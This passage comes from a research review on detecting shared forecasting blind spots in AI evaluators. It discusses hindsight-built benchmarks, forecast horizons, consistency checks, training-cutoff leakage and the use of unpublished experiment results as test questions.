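Writing questions about pending events means waiting for the answers. It is faster to take an article that reports an outcome and write a question that someone might have asked beforehand. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) used this method in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to build Daily Oracle, a benchmark of 31,510 questions based on news from 2020 to 2024. For six articles a day, a language model summarised the new events, wrote questions with their answers, added wrong options to the multiple-choice questions, and scored the results against seven criteria.

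Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses events that never happen and so never appear in the news. This can make evaluators appear to share a blind spot when they don't. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, and journalists report 90% of those that happen but only 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 possible events, they will report 90 of the 100 that happen and 45 of the 900 that don't. Two thirds of the questions based on these reports will resolve Yes. Evaluators that correctly forecast 10% will all seem far too pessimistic, with a mean signed error of −0.57, while evaluators that forecast 60% will seem almost unbiased.

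Daily Oracle avoids this imbalance by telling the model to write one True-or-False question with the answer Yes and one with the answer No for each article. But the instructions then set the share of Yes answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether evaluators overestimate how often events happen in the real world. The wording can also reveal the answer. One question was whether a US House committee would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok, and the answer was Yes. Someone writing before the vote would have had little reason to ask about unanimity.

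The checks also let through questions that were not forecasts. One asked how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. Dai and colleagues found that the filter's decisions to accept or reject 60 questions matched the consensus of four people in 85% of cases. The four people agreed only modestly with one another, so their consensus is an uncertain standard. The benchmark also counts refusals as wrong answers, so researchers using it to look for shared errors should remove them.

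Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, a collection of training questions, from news articles. DeepSeek v3 wrote 744,963 questions from about 248,000 articles, and Llama-4-Maverick checked them and picked the best one from each article. Over 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer, although the prompt had instructed DeepSeek v3 to avoid this. Rewriting or rejecting questions fixed about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer text caught the rest. The final set has 52,183 questions.

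A model trained on questions that still contained leaked answers became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. In a test of evaluators, a leak would let them agree on the correct answer without any analysis, yet they would seem to have converged through analysis. An exact text search for the answer also misses hints that don't name it.

OpenForesight's open-ended questions avoid the problem of choosing between Yes and No, but they often assume that something will happen. The question about Ukraine's prime minister, for example, assumes that parliament will confirm someone by the deadline, so evaluators that always expect scheduled votes to take place on time would score no worse on it for that expectation. Another problem is that an article may describe an event that other outlets covered weeks earlier. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues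 used Grok 4.1 Fast with web search to find when each answer was first known. They also kept only questions that Grok could answer with search, which makes the answers more reliable but, like Bosse and colleagues' resolvability check, removes subjects that an AI model has difficulty looking up.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, adapted this method to produce 1,000 questions with numerical answers. They asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The best model's ranges contained it 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's 61.5%. All 11 were overconfident, which looks like a shared blind spot. However, some of the shortfall may come from the choice of questions, because surprising numbers are more likely to make the news. Other questions may have been too easy, such as one about the annual climate finance that developed countries agreed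 to provide by 2035. Governments had settled that figure in November 2024, before any of the articles available to the models were published. Asking for ranges on unpublished figures chosen from a release calendar would show how much of the overconfidence remains.

Questions written in hindsight are still a cheap way to find candidate blind spots, as long as researchers test the candidates on pending events. Hindsight is also useful for diagnosis. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), one process writes questions from news and prediction markets, and a separate process gathers evidence and explanations after the outcomes are known. (The workflow that Wang and colleagues use can generate questions for any past forecast date.)

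### How a better forecaster reasoned

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used the questions from Bosse and colleagues' system to study how AI models reason. They removed those with ambiguous rules, doubtful outcomes or answers that were already knowable, which left 1,417. For each question they had saved about 10,100 web pages, so that later models could do their research as if it were still October 2025. The benchmark, called BTF-2, will be useful only for a limited time, because Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, already appeared to know things that were not public in October.

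Four models made forecasts under two conditions. In one they did their own research, and in the other they all received the same research summaries.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus had the best score when it did its own research, but Gemini made better use of the shared summaries. Evaluators with similar scores may therefore fail at different stages, some by missing evidence and others by misjudging it.

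Liptay and colleagues also ran Opus eight times on each of 200 questions that had been difficult for Gemini 3 Pro. On 89 of them, all eight runs favored the wrong outcome. This may reflect a blind spot that models from two companies share, but the researchers had chosen the questions partly for Gemini's poor Brier scores, and even a good forecast scores poorly when an unlikely outcome occurs. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the evidence was missing, the question was too hard or the outcome was improbable.

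Liptay and colleagues built a stronger forecaster to reduce the role of luck. It scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus, on the 1,367 questions that both answered. Its methods included averaging several runs and correcting for past miscalibration. FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, reports that the new forecaster's average forecast was 29.2% and that 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes. The models in the earlier test had averaged at least 37% on nearly the same questions, so their overestimate was probably avoidable. The evidence is not conclusive, because Liptay and colleagues say they may have fitted the forecaster too closely to these questions.

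Gemini 3.1 Pro then ranked ten elements of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each written explanation. The pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and asks why, was in the top three in 38% of the stronger forecaster's explanations, compared with 4% to 10% for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Considering other perspectives was in the top three in 20%, compared with 2% to 5%. The stronger forecaster also gave more attention to rare, disruptive events, though these were seldom in the top three for any forecaster.

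Only the stronger forecaster wrote its explanations to a set structure, so the format may account for much of the difference. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the three models share a blind spot about their own uncertainty. FutureSearch says in *measuring ai self awareness* that it does not know whether the lack of pre-mortems causes the worse accuracy.

Human experts examined 130 Opus forecasts that had the worst Brier scores or scored furthest behind the stronger forecaster. They judged most of these forecasts to be good and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. The errors included treating leaders' stated plans as commitments, overlooking leaders' incentives, and relying on past frequencies after circumstances had changed.

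In one case, a Nigerian university lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, and Opus gave a 72% chance that it would call another strike of at least a week. Opus relied on the union president's threat that the next action would be "total." During its research, Opus noted that he had also said the union would meet before deciding, but it left this out of its final reasoning. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, partly because negotiations were progressing, and no qualifying strike took place.

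The other published case concerns a long-delayed recycling bill in Brazil. Opus made 17 searches about the bill and its procedure but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. It gave the bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. The stronger forecaster gave 70%, reasoning that the government would want an environmental law to show its guests. The bill passed 12 days before the summit. In a second run, Opus found information about COP30 but still gave only 35%, so better searching alone would not have fixed the forecast.

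Neither case proves that the evaluators share a blind spot, because the experts read only Opus's forecasts. The stronger forecaster is also an imperfect reference, because it was itself built from AI agents and could easily miss something that all current models miss. An expert panel that forecast the same questions before the outcomes were known would be a better reference.

Still, the strike forecast fits with two other findings. Bosse and colleagues' question writer treated institutions' announced plans as uncertain when they almost never came true on time, and the evaluators expected too many events to happen overall. On the successor to BTF-2, which has 2,386 questions from 2026, FutureSearch reports that Claude Opus 5's largest wins over other models were mostly well-judged No forecasts on questions with deadlines. The other models may have been too ready to believe that things would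 happen on time. FutureSearch noticed this after the outcomes were known, so the pattern needs testing on new questions. Researchers could draw announced plans with deadlines from event calendars, word every question so that Yes means the plan is completed on time, and compare each evaluator's signed error with that of the expert panel.

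## Short and long horizons

Institutions rarely finish an announced plan within three months, but many finish within three years. Evaluators that expect too many plans to finish on time may be misjudging the institutions or paying too little attention to the deadline. Asking about the same event at several horizons, instead of just one, can separate these errors.

### What changes with the horizon

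A forecast of whether a prime minister will still be in office next month depends mostly on current news, such as an upcoming confidence vote. For the same question ten years out, the forecast depends much more on the base rate (how long prime ministers in that country usually serve) and on structural causes such as term limits. Evaluators can therefore share a blind spot at one horizon and not at another.

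Over short horizons, AI evaluators may all miss a scheduled decision. Suppose a city council approves a stadium project in about one month out of twenty, and will vote on a new one on the 20th of this month. Evaluators that rely on the past rate will put the chance of approval this month at 5%, however much support the project has. Researchers can expose the mistake by asking for the probability of approval by the 19th and by the 21st. The two answers should be very different if an evaluator has accounted for the vote, and will be nearly the same if it hasn't.

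On long-horizon questions, evaluators may assume that present conditions will last. If a ruling coalition has a 10% chance of breaking up each year, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Evaluators that give it 80% are forecasting as if the annual risk were about 2%. On a one-year question, the same belief produces a forecast of 98% instead of 90%. Researchers would need more than 50 independent outcomes to distinguish the one-year error from luck, but only about five to detect the ten-year error, although they would have to wait ten years for those outcomes.

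Distant events are not always harder to forecast. The table shows an event with a 5% chance of happening each month until it does.

| Time allowed | Chance that it happens | Best achievable Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 0.048 |
| 3 months | 14% | 0.122 |
| 1 year | 46% | 0.248 |
| 3 years | 84% | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 95% | 0.044 |

The last column shows the irreducible uncertainty, which rises as the horizon lengthens until the event is about as likely as not, and then falls. Because of this uncertainty, even a perfect forecaster would score five times worse at one year than at one month. A worse score at a longer horizon is therefore a sign of a blind spot only if a reference forecast for the same horizon did better.

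The wait for answers also pushes tests towards short horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system typically appears on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it first submits forecasts, when only its 7-day forecasts have come due. It appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days, when its 30-day forecasts have also come due. A new system's first ranking on data-series questions therefore doesn't measure how well it forecasts the coming year.

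### One event, several deadlines

If an event has the same chance h of happening in each month, its chance of happening within n months is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A constant 5% chance each month implies a chance of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over a year. Suppose an evaluator gives an event a 5% chance of happening in the first month and 15% over the whole year. If nothing happens in the first month, these forecasts imply a chance of (0.15 − 0.05)/0.95, or 10.5%, over the other eleven months, which is about 1% a month. Either the evaluator is predicting that the monthly risk will fall by about four fifths after the first month, or it is not adequately accounting for the length of the period.

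Sometimes the risk does fall over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two companies are secretly negotiating a merger, and that such talks would have a 50% chance of leading to an announcement in any month. The chance of an announcement is then 5% in the first month but only about 10% over the year, because each month without an announcement makes it less likely that the talks exist. Even a forecast of 15% for the year would be too high in this case.

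Researchers can find out what an evaluator expects by also asking how likely an announcement is in February if there is none in January. An evaluator that expects the risk to fall sharply should answer well below 5%. If it answers 5% for February, and 5% for every later month given no announcement before then, its forecast for the year contradicts its monthly forecasts. Researchers can also ask about events that happen at a steady rate, such as earthquakes above a certain magnitude in a large region, because past records provide a reference forecast for every deadline.

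If five evaluators all give 5% for one month and 15% for one year on many such events, researchers have found a shared error before any of the questions resolve. Either forecast could be the wrong one. A 15% chance over a year corresponds to about 1.3% a month, so the monthly forecast may be too high rather than the annual one too low. Researchers can settle this using the past rate of such events or the outcomes of the one-month questions, which arrive quickly.

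Each deadline should go into a separate prompt, because an evaluator given several deadlines together can adjust its answers to make them consistent. Karger and colleagues gave models all eight ForecastBench dates at once and, in their main prompt, told them to output a different probability for each date. That instruction might have led a model to account for a deadline it would normally ignore.

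The constant-risk formula also applies only to questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. ForecastBench's data-series questions are about a value on a certain date, so the right comparison depends on how the series moves. The share price in the earlier example has no drift and a standard deviation of 5% over a month. If its monthly changes are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches about 17% after a year. The chance that the price is up more than 10% should then rise from 2.3% after one month to about 28% after twelve. A temperature forecast should instead follow the seasons.

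Karger and colleagues (2024) averaged the forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so their results do not show how accuracy changed with the horizon. But they archived the separate forecasts, and other researchers can use these to make the comparison, now including the one-year forecasts that came due in July 2025. Researchers should treat the eight forecasts on a question as a question cluster, because a share price that jumps in the first week and stays high can make all of an evaluator's later forecasts look wrong as well.

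### Forecasts made closer to the outcome

Researchers can also keep the outcome fixed and repeat the forecast as it approaches, which tests whether evaluators use new information. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 events from Polymarket, each at three or more dates in the past. On each date, the models could search a collection of news articles published up to then, and they did not see their earlier forecasts. Their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so 0.25 has no special meaning on this scale.)

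Without research tools, the models' scores stayed flat, so knowing that the deadline was closer did not help by itself. The gains were also largest at dates when the models recorded more new evidence. But Ye and colleagues favoured dates when the market had moved or there was a lot of news, and left out events with poor news coverage. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary date or for an obscure event.

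News made less difference in football. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) asked seven models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models forecast each match at the start of the tournament stage, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. Each time, they forecast with and without web search and with two styles of prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

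With web search, the average Brier score improved by 0.0054 between the first forecast and the second, and by 0.0021 between the second and the third. On the three-outcome scale used here, a forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. Turning on web search improved the 24-hour forecasts by 0.023, about three times the combined gain from waiting.

The models may have overlooked late news about injuries and line-ups, or the news may have contained little useful information. Comparing the models with bookmakers at all three times would help to show which. If the bookmakers' odds improved much more than the models' forecasts, the models missed useful information. Schröder and colleagues compare only the final forecasts with bookmakers' closing odds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score nearly matched the bookmakers' (0.497 against 0.498). Gemini, at least, is therefore unlikely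 to have had a large average error just before kickoff.

The seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. This figure depends only on the forecasts, whereas a correlation between errors also depends on the outcomes, so it shows that the models gave similar forecasts. Gemini matched the bookmakers well, so much of the agreement was probably convergence on the right probabilities.

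The forecasts made before the tournament include a more suspicious case. All 28 combinations of model, search setting and prompt picked Portugal to win Group K, but Colombia won. This is only one outcome, though, and all 28 picked the winner in ten of the other eleven groups. Researchers could compare the models' probabilities with the pre-tournament betting odds. If the bookmakers were much less confident in Portugal, the models may have missed something about the group.

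### A market that improves faster

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models with the prices on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for betting on events. They used 150 Yes-or-No markets and collected forecasts at five points in each market's life, without showing the models the prices. Their measure was the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

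A positive score means the model beat the market. The table gives the number of models that beat the market and the results with web search for the two models that did best at the start among those from the largest US developers.

| Share of the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | 0 |
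| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | 0 |

The scores could have fallen even if the models became more accurate, because the market may have improved faster. Suppose the market's Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.05 while a model's improves from 0.17 to 0.09. The model's error almost halves, but its skill score falls from +0.15 to −0.80. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which plots Brier scores against the time left before resolution, found that models and markets generally both became more accurate as the outcome approached, but the markets reacted faster to breaking news and overtook the models that had been ahead.

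The skill scores can still show how much fresh information helped, because the market's score cancels out when the same model is compared with and without search. Search reduced Claude's Brier score by about 18% at the first point and about 43% at the last. It made GPT-5.2's score about 5% worse at the first point and 31% better at the last. Up-to-date news therefore seems to matter most near the end, and evaluators without it are likely to make the same mistakes because they all lack the same facts.

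Even with search, the models may have had less information than the traders. Lee and colleagues restricted the search to pages published before the forecast date, while the market price could also reflect that day's news. Half of the markets lasted 89 days or less, so the last forecast usually came within a day of closing, when the missing day of news could matter a great deal.

The results are also weaker evidence about horizons than they seem. The markets lasted between 2 and 337 days, so the halfway point could be anywhere from one day to more than five months before closing. The models also did best on markets priced near 50%, where seven of the ten were ahead. Prices usually move away from 50% as the answer becomes clear, so the models' early advantage may come from the uncertainty of young markets rather than from the longer horizon. Lee and colleagues do not separate these effects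 and report no confidence intervals.

### Horizons of years

Questions with distant deadlines can mislead researchers who score them too early. A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve Yes at any time, but usually cannot resolve No until the deadline. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening in any year, and evaluators correctly give each one a 40% chance of happening within ten years. After two years, about ten events will have happened, and only those questions will have resolved. The evaluators' mean signed error on them will be −0.60, even though all their forecasts were correct. Researchers can avoid this by waiting for the deadline before scoring any of the questions, or by adding earlier deadlines and scoring the forecasts for each one when it passes.

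*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plots the Metaculus community's Brier scores against the time left until resolution. The plot includes only resolved questions, so it may have this bias. The post also calculates the score to expect if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, which is useful for evaluators too. Forecasts of 10% should average 0.09 at any horizon. If evaluators' 10% forecasts average 0.09 at one month but 0.21 at three years, a quarter of the distant events must have happened, and the evaluators were overconfident about them.

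Evidence about human forecasts over decades is scarce. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. A panel of specialists may therefore be a good long-range reference on some subjects and no better than well-informed generalists on others. Researchers can get an early indication of where specialists will help by comparing the two groups' short-range forecasts.

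Slow-moving variables also make it easy to score well while assuming that nothing will change. If 2 of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons, evaluators that gave every country a 0% chance have a Brier score of 0.02. A forecaster that knew the correct overall rate, but not which countries would acquire weapons, would score 0.0196. This difference is so small that it would hardly reveal that the evaluators had ruled out change. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the evaluators gave higher probabilities to the countries that did acquire weapons, and by comparing their average forecast with the past rate.

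### Consistency checks before the outcome

While researchers wait for long-range outcomes, they can check whether an evaluator's forecasts are logically compatible. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. Writing F for the evaluator's forecast, three of them are:

- Negation: F(A) + F(not A) = 1.
- Consequence: if A implies B, then F(A) ≤ F(B). For example, an event cannot be more likely to happen by June than by December.
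- Conditional probability: F(A) × F(B if A) = F(A and B).

Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. An evaluator that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election would lose money to such a bettor whoever won. For forecasts p and q of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

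violation = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Smaller violations pass, to allow for slight variation in a model's answers between attempts.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that resolved between May and August 2024. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some consistency checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks predicted accuracy poorly. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, but it is still a hypothesis that the correlation holds over several years.

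The correlation may also arise because more capable models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting. If so, consistency would not help much in choosing between evaluators of similar ability. Paleka and colleagues' other experiment supports this explanation. They adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain inconsistencies, which improved consistency on the checks they had targeted but not on the others, and did not make the forecasts more accurate.

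Evaluators can also be consistent and all wrong. Suppose five evaluators give an event a 1% chance in any month and 11% over a year. These forecasts are consistent, but if the true risk is 5% a month, the chance over a year is about 46%. All five may have learned the 1% from the same outdated source. Consistency checks cannot find this shared mistake, because each evaluator reasons correctly from the same false premise, so only outcomes or an independent reference forecast can reveal it.

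A violation is stronger evidence because at least one of the forecasts involved must be wrong. To find a shared blind spot, researchers should record the direction of each violation as well as its size. In LLM-SoccerArena, each model gave all 48 teams a probability of reaching the semifinals. These probabilities should add up to four, but several sets did not, and the size of the discrepancy depended strongly on the model. That looks more like a weakness of particular models than a blind spot they all share. If every model's total had been well above four, all the models would have been overestimating the teams' chances.

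An evaluator that neglects time can pass all of these checks. If it gives an event a 5% chance of happening within a month and a 15% chance within a year, it passes the consequence check because the longer period has the higher probability. It would pass even if it gave 5% for both. Researchers therefore also need the constant-risk comparison.

### Models that retire before the outcome

Developers replace their models much faster than long-range questions resolve. The ten-year forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected in July 2024 come due in July 2034, and by then nobody is likely to rely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an evaluator. Even the three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, around when the benchmark's guaranteed funding ends.

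A model can become unavailable much sooner. Paleka and colleagues could not test an earlier group's forecasters because the models were no longer accessible. Schröder and colleagues lost more than half of Claude Fable 5's scheduled forecasts during a single World Cup and had to leave the model out of their main analysis. They attribute the loss to a pause caused by US sanctions.

Old questions are not a fair test of new models, because training data with a later cutoff may already contain the outcomes. Fair ten-year results therefore exist only for models at least ten years old.

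Researchers can score archived forecasts long after the model that made them has been retired, and can check whether several generations of models made the same error. But they cannot ask a retired model new questions. If the outcomes suggest that it ignored deadlines, they cannot ask it about a different deadline or repeat a question to measure how much its answers vary. Researchers can keep running a model whose weights are public, but a live web search would now give it information from after the original forecast date.

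Ye and colleagues' collection of 18.8 million dated articles partly solves that problem by recreating the news available on a past date. It starts in March 2025 and contains only news, so it cannot recreate everything an evaluator could have found. It can be used to test new models only on events after their training cutoffs, and long-range questions from the past will rarely qualify.

Researchers can learn more from long-range questions by asking them again every year until they resolve, each time using the evaluators people rely on that year. A question first asked in 2024 that resolves in 2034 will then provide a ten-year result for the 2024 models and a one-year result for the 2033 models. The repeated forecasts may also make the early results relevant to newer models. Suppose evaluators from 2024 and 2030 gave similar probabilities, for similar reasons, across a whole class of questions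 with ten-year deadlines. An error found in the 2024 forecasts in 2034 would then be a good reason to look for the same error in the 2030 forecasts, six years before those questions resolve.

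## Subjects absent from training data

Evaluators that learned from the same articles may repeat the same mistaken opinions. Researchers can test whether this explains a shared error by asking about subjects on which the training data contains few opinions. Asking about events after the training cutoff is often not enough.

### Three kinds of novelty

The Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision is a new event in a familiar field. The training data cannot contain the outcome, but they contain decades of commentary on earlier decisions. If most commentators believe that the Federal Reserve avoids surprises before an election, evaluators can all apply that belief to the next meeting and make the same mistake.

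Other subjects are thinly documented. Suppose two herding communities in South Sudan have agreed a truce over grazing land, and the question is whether it will last until the rains. The only writing about the truce may be a few aid agency reports, so there is no conventional wisdom for evaluators to absorb.

An outcome can also be known but not yet public. For example, an economist may know whether text-message reminders raised vaccination rates in a trial but not have released the result. Nobody outside the team has commented on that result, so evaluators have no existing answer to repeat. They may still have learned the general view that reminders work, so they can draw on common opinion more than they can with the truce.

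If evaluators err in the same direction about many such truces, they probably did not pick up the error from articles about them. They may reason similarly, or they may all treat a local truce like a widely reported ceasefire.

Thin documentation also weakens the test. A market on the truce would have few traders, and they would rely on the same few reports as the evaluators. If the traders make the same mistake as the evaluators, comparing the market price with the evaluators' forecasts won't reveal it. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that the truce held, because a breach may never appear in ACLED's records if no journalist visits the area. Unpublished experiments are easier to score, because the study supplies the answer and specialists in the field can provide a reference forecast.

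### Errors before and after a training cutoff

New events in familiar fields are the easiest to collect. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 Yes-or-No questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. They gave four Claude and two Qwen models only the questions, without search. They compared markets that resolved by the end of 2024 with those that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The table shows the average correlation between two models' squared errors.

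| Pairs of models | Earlier markets | Later markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| The two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| All 15 pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Li, Li and Cong conclude that the best models converge on the same hedged forecasts when they cannot recall the outcome. Hedging would raise the correlation between models' squared errors, because those errors also depend on the shared outcome. If one model always answers 0.25 and another always answers 0.35, both have a small squared error when the outcome is No and a large one when it is Yes, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. Correlating the forecasts themselves would be a better test of convergence.

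Another possibility is that uneven memorisation had lowered the earlier correlation. A model that remembers an outcome has a squared error near zero, while one that doesn't has an ordinary error. Given the size and spread of the Claude models' later errors, a correlation of 0.75 would fall to about 0.53 if each model perfectly remembered its own random 18% of the outcomes. The Qwen pair fits this explanation. Li, Li and Cong put its cutoff at about October 2023 and treat both groups of markets as new to it, and its correlation hardly changed. (Their sample starts in 2021, so Qwen may have seen some of the earliest outcomes.)

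But if the Claude models had perfectly remembered 18% of the outcomes of the earlier markets, they should have scored better on those markets than on the later ones. They did slightly worse, with Brier scores of 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier markets and 0.183 to 0.192 on the later ones. If they had remembered that many outcomes, their scores on the rest of the earlier markets would have been between 0.24 and 0.27, worse than the base-rate reference of 0.233.

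Faulty memory is more plausible. Li, Li and Cong split the Brier score for the Opus models into its components. On the earlier markets, the forecasts better separated events that happened from those that didn't than on the later ones (0.048 against 0.034, where higher is better), but they were less well calibrated (0.023 against 0.012, where lower is better). Models with partial memories of different events could make different confident mistakes, which would lower the correlation without improving the scores. On later markets they would have less to remember and more reason to hedge, so both explanations may be partly right. If so, tests on old questions make evaluators look more independent than they are.

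The boundary between the two groups is also too early. Li, Li and Cong intended the later markets to be new to all four Claude models, but they list cutoffs after June 2025 for three of them: July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Of the 1,152 later markets in the correlation analysis, 488 resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff. The paper also gives that model's release date as December 2025, a month before its cutoff, so at least one of the two dates must be wrong.

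Because of this mistake, the existing data can test the memory explanation. If uneven memory lowers correlations, Sonnet 4.6's errors should resemble the other Claude models' errors less on those 488 markets than on the 664 that resolved later.

Li, Li and Cong also used trading volume as a rough measure of how prominent an event was. On the earlier markets, each Claude model's Brier score was 0.005 to 0.026 better for the most heavily traded third than for the least traded third, but on the later markets it was 0.005 to 0.019 worse. They infer that models remember prominent events, and that new prominent events are relatively hard to forecast.

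The evidence for this is weak. Each third contains at most about 500 markets, so chance would typically move such a gap by more than 0.01, probably in the same direction for all four models. The larger Qwen model also went from 0.018 better to 0.014 worse, although its training data supposedly contained neither group. If so, memory cannot explain the reversal. The heavily traded markets in the later group may have been harder to forecast.

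### Checking for leaks

Even a correct boundary would depend on the developers' stated cutoffs, which are only estimates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable. In one test, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

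Paleka, Goel and colleagues consider a model's release date a safer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff, because the weights rarely change after release. A developer can still add later facts to the system prompt, so researchers should check the prompt too.

The way researchers select a question can also reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and researchers put the question to a model in 2025. A model that knows the question has resolved can work out that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues estimate that a model could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another this way. Evaluators that all notice the clue will agree on the right answer, which looks like correct convergence. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions for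 which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the test date.

Search engines can leak information too, even when they return only old pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, an association that dates from the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Xu and colleagues describe a related problem they call feature leakage, in which a model receives figures that were not available on the forecast date, such as a revised economic statistic.

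*Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that interpret central bank statements, uses several tests for memory. One gives a model only a date and asks about an outcome. Another compares versions of a model trained up to different dates, to see whether each does better on outcomes its training data could have contained. A third estimates whether a model has seen a particular document.

A correct answer to a date-only question does not prove that the model memorized the outcome. If inflation rose in all four quarters of a year, a model that learned only the general trend will be right about each one. Researchers should compare the model with a forecaster that predicts from the trend, because comparing it with random guessing would exaggerate the leak.

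Asking a model to ignore what it knows is also unreliable. Li, Li and Cong cite research in which models told to forget later events did not forecast like models that had never learned about those events. Researchers also need to check every evaluator separately, because a leak that reaches only some of them can make a shared blind spot look like a disagreement.

### Unpublished results as questions

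Economists often register a description of an experiment before they know its results, and other researchers can turn these descriptions into questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) did this for papers whose results first appeared in 2026. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast the effects without search, each on papers released after its stated cutoff.

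The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, answered 862 questions from 21 of these papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

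Experiments have an advantage over one-off events, because a reported effect usually comes with a standard error. Researchers can use it to remove the part of the error that comes from chance differences between samples:

adjusted squared error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − standard error²]

For the questions with a standard error, this adjustment reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, so sampling noise accounts for nearly two fifths of the original figure.

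Vivalt studied the size of the models' errors more than their direction. A few papers account for much of the total error, so a natural next step would be to check whether all the models erred on the same papers and in the same direction. The number of papers (36) matters more here than the number of questions (1,459), because effects from the same experiment form a question cluster.

To check for leaks, Vivalt excluded papers released before a model's cutoff, searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and the press, and asked the models whether they recognised any results. The models recognised none from the papers in the study, but did recognise some from papers already excluded for earlier disclosure. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model had forecast best, and the models' forecasts were still more accurate than the average effect in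 the remaining papers. This is a sensible check on forecasting skill, but it would be a mistake in a search for shared blind spots, because removing the questions that evaluators got right would make their errors look more widely shared than they are.

The sample also favours well-documented experiments. Claude Opus 5 drafted 14,103 questions from the registrations, but most could not be matched to a result precise enough to use. The models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions, so they may be less accurate on vaguely described experiments.

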